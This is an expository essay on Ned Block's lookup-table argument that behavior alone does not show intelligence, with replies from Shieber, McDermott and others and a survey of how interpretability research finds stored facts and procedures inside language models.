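# Block's lookup-table argument and the mechanisms found inside neural networks

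## Block's lookup-table machine, and how a trained network is examined

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that can converse for an hour on any subject as sensibly as a person would. The machine finds its replies in an enormous stored list, and Block judged that it has no intelligence at all. He thought that even when two systems behave alike, the way one of them produces its answers can show that it has no intelligence. He used the name psychologism for the thesis that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing behind it.

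Block uses "intelligence" to mean something like having thought or reason, not the quality that makes one person cleverer than another. Someone who is very bad at puzzles still has intelligence in this sense. The question of whether the machine is intelligent is also separate from whether it feels anything.

### The machine

Block designed his machine around a test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each in a separate room, for a fixed period, say an hour. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. The fixed period makes the number of possible conversations finite, because a keyboard has a limited number of keys and a typist can press only so many of them in an hour. In principle, one could list every conversation that two parties could type in that time. Block calls each item on the list a typable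 string.

Most of the strings on the list are junk, so the programmers keep only those that a reader could take for a conversation in which at least one party talks sense. If the judge goes first and the parties alternate sentences, the machine's sentences are the even-numbered ones. Only those have to be sensible, because the judge may type anything. The standard is also fairly loose, since nonsense counts as a sensible reply to a judge who has just asked for nonsense. The programmers do all the thinking at this stage, deciding about every string before any judge sits down. Block therefore imagines a large and clever team with a very large grant, and he suggests that they give the machine the character of one definite person, such as his Aunt Bertha.

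The judge types a sentence, A. The machine searches its list for strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence, B. The judge types C. The machine then searches for strings that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up. It always finds a match, because the list includes sensible replies to whatever the judge might say. Each search uses the whole conversation so far, so a reply can fit something the judge typed forty minutes earlier.

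A list of this kind stores the same sentences many times, because many strings begin the same way. Block therefore gives a variant that stores each shared beginning once. The programmers write down every possible opening remark and a single sensible reply to each. Below each reply they write every remark the judge could make next in the time remaining, and below each of those, a single reply. This forms a branching tree in which a conversation is one path from top to bottom. The machine only has to follow the branch that matches what the judge types.

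In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, a textbook chapter from the 1990s, Block follows one such path, with an Aunt Bubbles in place of Aunt Bertha. The judge types "Explain general relativity," and the machine gives the reply the programmers stored under that remark, "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." The judge then types a long run of x's and y's. The tree contains this line too, along with everything else a judge might type at that point, and the reply stored under it is "My nephew warned me that you might type some weird messages." This sounds like a slightly impatient aunt who remembers mentioning her nephew a moment ago. But the machine has no record of the nephew apart from its position in the tree, and a programmer thought of the reply while looking at the three lines above it. In 1981 Block wrote that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and in the later chapter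 he compares it to a jukebox. According to the chapter, Stephen White came up with the same machine independently in 1982, and Frank Jackson nicknamed it Blockhead in a 1993 work.

### How big it would have to be

Block took up the obvious complaint that nobody could build such a thing. The psychologist George Miller and his coauthors had estimated in 1960 that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily" as he admits, that 10^15 of them also mean something, and that an hour's conversation has room for about 100. Each of the 100 places can then hold any of 10^15 sentences, which gives

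(10^15)^100 = 10^1500

strings. That is more than the number of particles in the universe.

The figure is rough in both directions. It counts every sequence of meaningful sentences, though most would make no sense as conversations and would never get onto the list. It also leaves out gibberish, typing errors and sentences of other lengths, which the judge is free to use. The tree is much smaller. If 50 of the 100 sentences belong to the machine, and the programmers store only one reply to each remark, then only the judge's 50 sentences vary and the number of complete paths falls to (10^15)^50, or 10^750, which is still far too many to build. Block mentions other ways to shrink the machine, such as holding the test in Basic English, a simplified English with 850 words, but he grants that they only postpone the explosion, since "the whole point of the machine is to substitute memory for intelligence."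 A conceivable machine is enough for his purpose, because he is disputing a claim about what intelligence is.

### What is inside a trained network

Block could say exactly how his machine works because he made it up. Nobody can explain a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so exactly. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the resulting mechanisms. So one can seriously suspect that a language model is a sort of Blockhead. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, propose treating this suspicion as the null hypothesis, the default that evidence has to overturn. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that findings from inside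 the models are making the suspicion hard to maintain. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, still describe a dispute between people who credit the models with human-like capacities and people who see shallow pattern matching.

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. Its basic units, called neurons, each take in several numbers, multiply each number by a weight, add up the products and pass on a result, usually after a simple further step such as replacing negative totals with zero. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier layers. Large language models have between 10^10 and 10^12 adjustable numbers, which are mainly weights. Activations are the values that the neurons produce while the network processes a particular input. They change from input to input, whereas the weights normally stay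 the same after training.

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics".) Each token becomes a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and the vectors pass up through the layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer has two main parts. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for the word "it", for example, can pick up information from the noun that "it" stands for. The feed-forward block, or MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their results to what was already there instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling, if h stands for the vectors that enter a layer, the layer computes

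h′ = h + Attention(h)

and passes on h′ + MLP(h′). This additive design is a great help to anyone who wants to look inside. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, it lets researchers break the computation down into the contributions of individual components.

At the top of the stack, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Training also uses next-token prediction. The weights start random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. The training procedure feeds in a stretch of text such as "The cat is on the", compares the model's prediction with the token that really came next, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this billions of times. Developers usually then train the model further using human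 ratings, to make it more useful and less offensive.

The text used for these adjustments is the training data. To find out whether a network has learned anything beyond it, researchers use test data, which are examples they have kept out of training. Keeping the two separate is hard when the training data include much of the web. If a test question has slipped in, the network may only be repeating an answer it saw in training, like a student who found the answer key online. Barez and colleagues note in their survey that even a single copy of a test in the training text can inflate the score. A test that was kept out of the training data is much better evidence, but it still measures only outputs. Barez and colleagues also warn that two models with identical input–output behavior may carry out radically different computations. This is very close to Block's starting point, except that here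 it is a practical problem about existing systems.

### Looking inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies a network's weights and activations to work out how it produces its outputs. Much of the evidence about stored answers and general procedures comes from a few of its methods.

**Probing** tests whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information. A researcher records the activations at one layer for many inputs, then trains a small separate program, called a probe, to predict a property of the input from them, such as whether a given word is a noun or a verb. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain the information, but this does not show that the network uses it. In the second part of their introduction, Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word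 from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Probing alone is therefore a way to find candidates for further tests.

**Ablation** gives more direct evidence of cause and effect. The researcher switches off part of the network, for example by setting its activations to zero, and measures what the network can no longer do. Neuroscientists have long studied brain lesions in a similar way. If the network loses one ability but keeps the others, the missing part was probably necessary for that ability. This inference can go wrong because a single neuron often helps to encode several unrelated things, so removing it damages several abilities at once. Other parts of the network also sometimes compensate, so an ablation shows no loss even though the missing part normally performs the function.

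**Activation patching** replaces an internal value instead of deleting it. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", and the model answers "Berlin". Next, the researcher runs the Germany prompt again but overwrites one component's activations with those saved from the France prompt. If the answer switches to "Paris", that component carries information that helps determine which of the two answers the model gives. Repeating this for each component shows where in the network the answer is determined.

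*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of patching by the direction of the swap. Putting a value from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether the component is necessary, while putting a normal value into a run on the altered prompt tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the right answer. Either way, patching reveals only what differs between the two prompts. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of two prompts that both ask for a capital city. Patching between them cannot show where the model determines that the answer is a city, because the prompts have that in common.

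With enough of these experiments, researchers can assemble a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a particular task. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied circuits for a simple copying task, in which the model sees a sequence of tokens, later sees the beginning of the same sequence again, and has to supply the token that followed the first time. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training text, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits looked different for rare and common tokens, but in every model except the smallest, a core that most of the conditions shared was enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A difference between circuits is therefore not enough to show that they use different mechanisms, such as one network looking up its answers while another works them out.

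The same researchers also checked that their methods can detect a real difference, and the check happens to reproduce the contrast in Block's example on a small scale. They trained small transformers on a task with two cues. Under one cue the network had to copy a token from the prompt, wherever it stood, and under the other it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table that paired each token with another. In six of the trained networks, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the circuit method then detected the difference too. So one network can contain both a stored table and a working procedure, and researchers can tell them apart, at least in a small network that they trained for the purpose.

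Large models are harder to examine. Barez and colleagues caution that an analysis may find one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behavior, and that most circuit methods explain the choice of a single token, not a whole reply. Still, researchers can now observe part of what happens inside a trained network, whereas Block had to stipulate what went on inside his machine. Experiments can therefore help determine whether a particular answer was retrieved from storage.

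## The argument that behavior is not enough for intelligence

Block meant his machine as a counterexample to a definition of intelligence. He first made that definition as hard to refute as he could.

The crudest version of the definition counts a system as intelligent if it passes Turing's test. This makes the test infallible, since a machine could not fail through bad luck or pass by accident. A better version requires only a disposition to pass, but it still depends too much on the judge. Some judges would reject an intelligent machine because of its machinelike style, and many are easy to fool. Block's example is ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It picks out key words, so anyone who mentions a father gets a stock reply about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in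 private.

Block therefore takes the judge out of the definition. He assumes for the sake of argument that someone could spell out, without mentioning minds, what makes a series of replies sensible, though he doubts that anyone could. Intelligence is then defined as the disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make.

### The older objections to behaviorism

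This is still a form of behaviorism, the view that to have a mind is to behave, or be disposed to behave, in certain ways. By 1981 most philosophers thought three objections had refuted behaviorist accounts of states such as pain and desire.

Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that what people are disposed to do depends on their other mental states. A behaviorist might say that wanting an ice cream cone is just being disposed to grab one when someone offers it. But a person who wants one will grab it only if she realizes what it is, and doesn't mistake it for a tube of axle grease, and if she has no stronger conflicting desire, such as not wanting to owe anyone a favor. So the behaviorist, who set out to explain a desire in terms of behavior, also has to mention beliefs and other desires.

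Hilary Putnam added the example of perfect actors, imagining people who feel pain but never show it. One can equally imagine people who feel nothing but flawlessly imitate agony. Finally, a paralyzed person can be in pain without wincing, as could a brain kept alive in a vat.

Block accepts all this for pain and desire. For intelligence, he argues, the objections show only that an intelligent being may fail to act intelligently, for example because it cannot move or prefers to play dumb. They give no example of a being without intelligence that acts intelligently in every situation. Someone who feels fine can fake a toothache, but anything that could fake intelligence perfectly would, it seems, have to be intelligent. Turing had claimed only that passing the test is enough for intelligence, not that every intelligent being would pass, so the objections do not refute his claim.

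Block then repairs the other half by replacing the word "disposition" with "capacity". Roughly, one can write out a disposition as a long list of statements of the form

if input i occurs, the system produces output o,

whereas the statements for a capacity also mention an internal state:

if the system is in state s and input i occurs, it produces output o.

The state might include working muscles, a wish to cooperate or, in a machine, intact fuses. A paralyzed person still has the capacity to respond sensibly, and so does a clever person who is pretending to be stupid. On the resulting capacity view, being intelligent means having the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block thinks this view avoids all three objections. A strict behaviorist might complain that mentioning internal states concedes too much. Block welcomes this complaint because he wants to show that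 the view is false even with the concession.

### The argument in steps

With the capacity view in place, his argument is short:

1. A machine that stores a complete table of sensible conversations has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.
2. The machine is not intelligent.
3. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence.
4. So whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it.

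Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had already briefly sketched the first three steps in 1956. The fourth step, psychologism, requires a little more than the third, because the table has to match some intelligent being in everything that being does or would do. Otherwise a critic could attribute the difference in intelligence to a difference in behavior. Block admits that he has not quite shown such a match, because programmers who write sensible lines for Aunt Bertha are not necessarily writing what the real aunt would say. To fix this, he imagines that they work from a complete psychological theory of her.

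The argument also applies to behavior other than typing. If a creature's senses can register only finitely many patterns in a given time, programmers could list those patterns too, and a table could then control a whole robot. Block argues that an intelligent creature could have such senses. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like movie cameras and deliver grids of black and white dots, and nobody would deny them intelligence for that reason.

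### Could such a machine exist?

A critic can attack premise 1 on the ground that the machine is physically impossible. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out just how impossible it is. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates the longest test that a complete table of a given size could pass. He takes English to carry about 5 bits of information per word and people to speak about 200 words a minute, which gives a rate β of about 16.7 bits per second. A conversation of t seconds can then go in 2^(βt) different ways, and the table needs at least one bit for each. If the machine can store S bits, the longest test it can pass is

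t = log2(S) / β

seconds. Shieber first lets the machine fill the universe and store one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10^-35 meters on a side. That is far denser than any real memory could be. S is then about 5 × 10^183, and the machine can keep talking for 36.6 seconds. A bigger universe would hardly help, because every additional second multiplies the storage needed by about 100,000. Making the radius ten times larger adds 0.6 seconds.

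A machine as big as the universe would also take billions of years to fetch an answer from its far side. Shieber therefore requires that a signal from the edge can arrive before the test ends, which lowers the limit on the test's length to about 27 seconds. The limit falls to 18 seconds if the information in a region depends on its surface area instead of its volume, as work on quantum gravity suggests. For a machine one mile in radius that stores a trillion bits per cubic centimeter, the limit is 5.6 seconds. Shieber concludes that these times are too short for a meaningful Turing test, and that the memorizing machine is therefore no objection to the test.

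The same formula applies to language models. A model with 10^12 parameters of 16 bits each could hold a complete table for less than three seconds of talk, or about nine words. So no such model can be a full Blockhead, with a stored entry for every conversation it could have. It could still store entries for some conversations and produce its replies in the rest some other way.

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, reached a similar conclusion about the table's size in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) by counting the remarks a judge could type. He allowed 500 characters per turn and, to keep the number down, restricted the judge mostly to the 10,000 most common English words. That still leaves about 3.3 × 10^367 possible remarks at a single turn, while the observable universe contains only about 2 × 10^185 Planck volumes. Even at one Planck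 volume per branch, the branches below one point in the tree would not fit in the universe, and the tree for an hour-long conversation has more than 10^17,500 such points.

McDermott uses the count to answer Block's suggestion that a machine with fairly few stored trees, plus a bag of tricks like ELIZA's, might talk as well as most people do and be small enough to exist. McDermott replies that "one man's tricks are another man's trade." Suppose the judge types that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A complete table needs separate subtrees for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and so on. A programmer would naturally save the name in a memory slot and use one subtree for all of them. But a program that saves a name and brings it back when the conversation calls for it does more than find its place in a table. A program with enough tricks of this kind to pass the test would be an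 ordinary piece of artificial intelligence, and nobody could assume it was trivial.

### Why Block thinks a conceivable machine is enough

Block replies to all such calculations that his point is conceptual, and he repeated this in an online discussion under the name NedBlock (2010). How good this reply is depends on what the capacity view claims.

If the view is a definition, or any other claim about what intelligence is, the reply works. A definition has to fit every case we can describe without contradiction, and the table machine is such a case. In an earlier paper, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Shieber accepts that the machine is conceptually possible and that passing the test therefore does not logically guarantee intelligence.

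The view could instead be a law of human psychology. Block replies that physics, not psychology, rules the machine out, through limits such as the speed of light and the amount of information that fits into a given space. One can imagine a world with different physics, where matter is infinitely divisible and creatures the size of electrons write out the whole table inside something as small as a head. People with exactly our psychology could live in that world beside the machine, so the laws of human psychology do not exclude it. And if intelligence and the capacity always went together because some cognitive structure produces the capacity, Block would say that intelligence is the structure, not the capacity. He also suggested, only as an additional point, that matter in our own universe might be infinitely divisible. That suggestion fails because, as Shieber points out, the limit based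 on surface area holds however finely matter divides.

The reply has no force against a weaker claim, that anything in the actual world that passes a long test is in fact intelligent. According to the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, this is all that Turing meant. A machine that could exist only under different physics is no counterexample to it. Shieber's earlier paper also shows how a test could support a claim about capacity, which covers all the remarks that the judge never makes. The judge picks k sequences of remarks at random from all the possible ones. If a system can handle fewer than half of the possible sequences, its chance of handling three quarters of the sample is below e^(-k/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. The storage limit then excludes a complete table as the explanation. (Shieber also considers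 writing a limit on storage into the definition itself, which is a different defense.)

So Block and Shieber can both be right. Block's machine need only be conceivable to refute the capacity view as an account of what intelligence is. If an actual machine converses for an hour, we can conclude that it is not working from a complete table, but not that it is intelligent. Shieber says that he has answered only Block's objection to the test, and that some other objection might succeed.

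### Is the table really unintelligent?

Block supports premise 2 mainly by describing what the machine does. It compares strings of letters until it finds a match, and then it types the next line. Most people who hear this agree at once that the machine is not intelligent, but critics have challenged both that judgment and Block's explanation for it.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behavior rather than its internal processing. He argues that the example supports a version of behaviorism, and he follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that, as far as psychology is concerned, there could be chaos inside.

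This works only if the machine's talk has a relevant flaw, and it is hard to find one. The machine knows nothing that happened after its programmers finished, but a person cut off from news for 25 years, like Robinson Crusoe, can still think. It stops when the hour is up, but people also stop when they die, although a critic may answer that they could go on forever if nothing interfered. Two judges who compared notes might find that the machine gives the same answers to the same remarks. As McDermott says, that would be true of any physical system that could be reset to its original state after each conversation.

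Broadening "behavior" to mean more than the words on the screen does not refute Block. In his later chapter, he notes how many assumptions about the mind ordinary descriptions of behavior already involve. A series of arm movements is throwing if it has one mental cause and a dance to get ants off if it has another. In this richer sense, one could say that the machine's linguistic behavior is at fault because it never answers a question and only produces text that looks like an answer. But anyone who says this has included the cause of the words in the description of the behavior, and so has conceded Block's point that the cause matters. To refute him, Ben-Yami needs a difference in the words themselves, and Block has described the case so that there is none within the hour.

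McDermott rejects Block's conclusion. He supposes that cognitive science succeeds and that someone writes a program of manageable size that models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to be intelligent. The program stores beliefs, such as that her husband's name is Herb. For each of the judge's remarks, it works out a reply from its beliefs and then updates them.

A compiler, a program that converts other programs into a more efficient form, then processes this program. The judge can type only finitely many things first, so the compiler replaces "read the remark" with a separate branch for each possible remark. The remark is known within each branch, so the compiler can compute the reply in advance and leave only an instruction to type it. It does the same for each later remark until the hour runs out. The result is an enormous list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this and then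 this, type that", which amounts to Block's table. The program no longer stores the belief about Herb in any one place, but his name appears in a huge number of branches. Every step preserves the program's behavior, and each is an extreme version of something compilers do all the time. McDermott sees no plausible step at which the intelligence could have disappeared, so he concludes that if the original program has mental states, the table has them too.

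The lack of a sharp dividing line does not prove that there is no difference, just as losing hair one strand at a time does not prove that there is no difference between a bald man and one with a full head of hair. To fill in a reply in advance, the compiler has to carry out the same steps the model would have used to produce it. All the work that made the model intelligent therefore takes place during the conversion, for every possible conversation, before the judge begins. Block attributes the intelligence his machine displays to its programmers, and he could attribute the converted model's to the compiler in the same way.

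McDermott's example shows that being able to write out a program's possible conversations as a table proves very little about whether the program is intelligent. Any program that runs for an hour has a finite tree of possible conversations, however cleverly it works, and someone with enough paper could write that tree down. Block's conclusion applies only to a machine that stores the tree and does nothing except look up its place in it.

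### Whose intelligence is it?

Block also says that all the intelligence the machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. He rejects the objection that the same could be said of any machine people build. If engineers build a machine that learns and solves problems by general methods, he argues, its intelligence is its own, just as a child's is, even though the parents had a lot to do with it. But when the table machine replies to a conversation with a clever pun, it does so because a particular programmer thought of that pun as a reply to that conversation.

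Another Jones, in a story that Block was told is true, plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. He plays the first grandmaster's move against the second, then the second's answer against the first, and so on. The grandmasters are really playing each other. Jones seems to be a genius until people learn his method, which he got from a comic book. Block uses the story to show that he is not inventing a new meaning for "intelligent", because people already discount a performance to the degree that it echoes someone else's intelligence.

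A two-way radio also passes on someone else's intelligence, but Block thinks his machine is different because its programmers never hear the judge, whereas the person at the other end of the radio has to hear the question. The machine therefore has a capacity to respond that the radio lacks, which makes it a counterexample to the capacity view. McDermott thinks the difference is only a delay. He imagines an actor who answers the judge live as Aunt Bertha, and then a crowd of actors who each prepare a reply to one possible next remark. Larger crowds prepare replies further ahead, until the actors have recorded the whole tree of possible conversations before the judge arrives. McDermott finds no point at which the judge stops talking to the actors, and concludes that a table with human authors should not be allowed to take the test.

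Block's argument would not support psychologism if the table were unintelligent only because people wrote its replies, since psychologism is about what happens inside the system. In a footnote, Block supposes that the same table came into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. He says that it would be just as unintelligent, because its information processing would still be "of the most elementary sort". Incredible luck, rather than the programmers, would explain why the replies are so good, but the machine would do exactly the same thing with the table.

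If Block's footnote is right, the origin of a neural network's answers does not settle whether the network is intelligent. People wrote the text it was trained on, but that is not enough to show that any intelligence it displays is borrowed from them. A network that works out its answers is not disqualified by the human origin of its training data, any more than people are disqualified by having had teachers. Nor is it enough to argue that the answers are the network's own because it learned them, since a table that a training procedure filled in is no more intelligent than one that appeared by accident.

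The human origin of the training text affects what a good answer is evidence for. If a language model makes a clever pun, the training text may have contained the pun after a very similar remark, in which case the credit belongs to whoever wrote it. Block thought it absurd to suspect that a person talks by playing back stored replies, since someone would have had to record both the remark and the response long ago. The suspicion is not absurd for a language model, because people have written down popular questions and their answers many times.

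But the people who wrote those texts were not preparing for every possible judge, and many conversations have no counterpart in the training data. When a model replies sensibly in one of these, nobody had already thought of that reply to that conversation, so it is not an echo in the way Jones's chess moves are. The process that produced it could still be very simple. ELIZA turns "You don't agree with me" into "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" by swapping a few pronouns, and it can do this with sentences Weizenbaum never saw.

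### The Martians

Block argues that psychologism does not limit intelligence to systems that work like people, though it may seem to. The philosopher Michael Dummett had written that a Martian or a robot that used language properly would deserve as much credit for knowing it as a human speaker, however different its internal mechanisms. Block sees some truth in this and gives his own Martian example to show that he can accept it.

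Block imagines that people meet Martians who behave just as humans do. The two species trade, read each other's journals and enjoy each other's movies. Then their psychologists compare notes and find that the two kinds of mind work quite differently, as if two teams of engineers had made different design choices throughout. One team might have built a reasoner that applies its rules directly to English sentences, while the other built one that first translates each sentence into an artificial language that makes its logical structure explicit, which takes extra work but allows simpler rules. Block says that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent.

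This is consistent with his argument because psychologism requires only that at least one kind of processing cannot produce intelligent behavior, not that all intelligent behavior come from the same kind. Block says very little about what the right kinds have in common, beyond suggesting that his machine lacks a certain "richness". He does not think he needs to say more, because one could reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better definition.

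Block is also unsure what he would say if human beings turned out to work like his machine. He compares the question to asking an atheist what would follow if he himself were God. The atheist can grant that God would then exist and still remain an atheist. The comparison is fair up to a point, but it shows how much Block relies on people not working that way. We have no such fact to start from for a neural network. His argument counts against a network only if the network does nothing but look up stored answers. It gives no reason to deny intelligence to a network that works differently from a brain, and it does not settle what to say about one that looks up some of its answers and works out the rest.

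## Lookup: stored answers inside trained networks

Block's machine uses exact lookup, which means it must find a perfect match for the whole conversation so far in its list. The list pairs each complete input with an output, so an unlisted input gets no answer. Similarly, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12.

Searching a long list takes time, so programmers often speed up exact lookup by hashing. A hash function turns each input into a number that looks random, and the program keeps the answer in the slot with that number. When the same input arrives again, the program recomputes the number and goes straight to the slot. The words "kitten" and "kitty" would normally get unrelated slots, so storing the answer to one still doesn't help the program answer the other.

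Approximate retrieval does not require an exact match. The philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, explains the difference with two programs that translate English words into French. The exact program stores "cat" with *chat* and "kitten" with *chaton*, and it cannot translate "kitty" because it has no entry for that word. The approximate program sorts words into buckets by the pairs of neighboring letters they contain. The bucket for *chat* has the pairs "ca" and "at", and the bucket for *chaton* has "ki", "it", "tt", "te" and "en". "Kitty" shares three pairs with the *chaton* bucket ("ki", "it" and "tt") and none with the *chat* bucket, so the program correctly answers *chaton* even though it never stored "kitty". It would also translate "kitchen" as *chaton*, because "kitchen" shares "ki", "it" and "en" with that bucket and no pairs with the other.

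### A layer that can act as a memory

A trained network contains no list that anyone could open and read, but its feed-forward layers can do something very like retrieval. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that these layers work as key-value memories, and Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe the hypothesis as widely held. Each neuron in the layer has a set of incoming weights, its key k, and a set of outgoing weights, its value v. If x is the vector that enters the layer, then, leaving out some constants, the layer computes

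MLP(x) = f(k₁·x) v₁ + f(k₂·x) v₂ + … + f(kₙ·x) vₙ

The product k·x is large when x contains the pattern that the key matches, and f turns negative products into zero or nearly zero. Each neuron therefore detects one pattern and adds its value vector to the output in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. Suppose a neuron adds 1 if the first name is Michael, adds 1 if the surname is Jordan, and subtracts 1. The result is positive only for Michael Jordan. If the neuron's value vector makes the word "basketball" more likely, the neuron stores the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball.

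Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) describes this process as a soft lookup. When the input equals a stored key, that key's term is large and the other terms are small, so the sum is close to the right value. The lookup is nearly exact if each key responds to a single input, and approximate if each key responds to a family of inputs. But the formula fits every feed-forward layer of this design, including one that performs a step in a general calculation, so calling a layer a key-value memory doesn't show that it stores answers.

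### How much a network can store

Better evidence comes from training networks on data they can only memorize. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels, so that a picture of a dog might be labeled "truck". The networks learned the labels even though no principle connects them with the pictures. Millière and Buckner take this result to show that deep networks can retrieve the answers to millions of randomly labeled examples.

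A network can store more items than it has neurons by giving each item its own direction in a space with many dimensions. Such a space has far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions, so the items interfere little with one another. Researchers call this superposition. They first studied it for general features of the data, but according to Yetman, Tom Henighan and colleagues found in 2023 that networks can also store individual training examples this way. They associated stored examples with overfitting (doing well only on the training data) and stored features with generalization.

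Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage in bits. They count a text as memorized to the extent that having the model lets someone write it down in fewer bits. But a model may shorten a text without having stored it. For example, a model that can do arithmetic makes it easy to write down the digits of 2^100 even if they were never in its training data. The researchers therefore subtract the saving that a good general model of the data would also provide. Random strings have no general patterns to learn, so any saving on them must come from storage.

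"How much do language models memorize?" (Morris et al., 2025) reports that transformers trained on random strings stored about 3.6 bits per parameter before adding more strings stopped increasing the total. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not go into storage. On real text, the models stored particular examples until their capacity was full. With more text than that, they stored less about particular examples and began to learn reusable patterns.

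The figure depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter for another family of transformers trained on random labels. It treats this as the amount those networks achieved, not an upper limit for the design.

Even the higher figure rules out a complete copy of a large model's training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/2,000 of the size of that text. If the text could be compressed to a tenth of its size, the model would still have room for only about half a percent of it. It could still hold many facts and a good number of passages word for word.

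### Trying to read a stored table

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, stores facts. They studied its recall of the sports of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Using ablation, they narrowed the lookup down to five feed-forward layers with about 50,000 neurons. For athletes whose names are two tokens long, these layers alone gave the right sport 86% of the time.

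The simplest hypothesis was that single neurons recognize whole names, as in the Michael Jordan example, and then supply everything the model has stored about the person. The Google DeepMind team's third post in the series reports several tests that gave evidence against this. Cutting the connections between the five layers damaged the answers, so the layers build on one another's results. The researchers also took nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could supply and switched off neurons one at a time. Different facts depended on mostly different neurons.

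They then considered a version of hashing. A neuron that merely adds a score for the first name to a score for the surname cannot respond to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who are basketball players, without also responding to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, because the same four scores make up both pairs. The early layers might avoid this by scrambling each full name into a pattern unrelated to other names, which later layers could then look up. If the early layers only scrambled names, a probe on them could not predict a new athlete's sport better than chance, but the probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The early layers also responded more strongly to names of athletes the model had learned about than to unknown combinations of the same names. The team concluded that pure hashing is false, though a partial version may be true and is very hard to test.

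In the fourth post, the Google DeepMind researchers argue that they should have expected to find little. They define a pure memorization task as one in which no example helps with any other. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers, for instance, doesn't help one work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. A calculation usually has meaningful intermediate results, such as the digit carried in an addition. In a pure memorization task, the intermediate layers have no such results to compute, because no property shared by several inputs points to the right answer. One can still describe a neuron by listing its outputs, for example 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, but that only turns the neuron into a small lookup table.

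Any neuron with a finite set of inputs has such a list, just as anyone could in principle write out an intelligent program's possible conversations as a tree. A neuron in an image network may have a list of outputs for 70,000 pictures, but there may also be a shorter description that fits new pictures, for instance that the neuron responds to a vertical edge on the left. The researchers argue that the list is the only description for memorized facts.

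This argument concerns the task, and the failed search in Pythia supports it only modestly, since better methods might have found more. The athletes are also an imperfect example of pure memorization, because a surname alone allows a somewhat better guess than no information. The team calls such cases memorization with rules of thumb. Another is English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be learned separately.

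It would be odd to count this kind of storage as evidence against a network's intelligence. People also know Michael Jordan's sport because they once heard or read it, and they could not have worked it out from his name.

### A lookup table on purpose

In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek put a literal lookup table inside a language model, in a design that Cheng and colleagues call Engram. They argue that ordinary transformers have no efficient way to look things up and so waste several layers on it. They cite an example from earlier work in which a model processes the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the word "Wales", the first two layers represent only a country, the fourth and fifth represent a royal title, and the sixth represents Diana.

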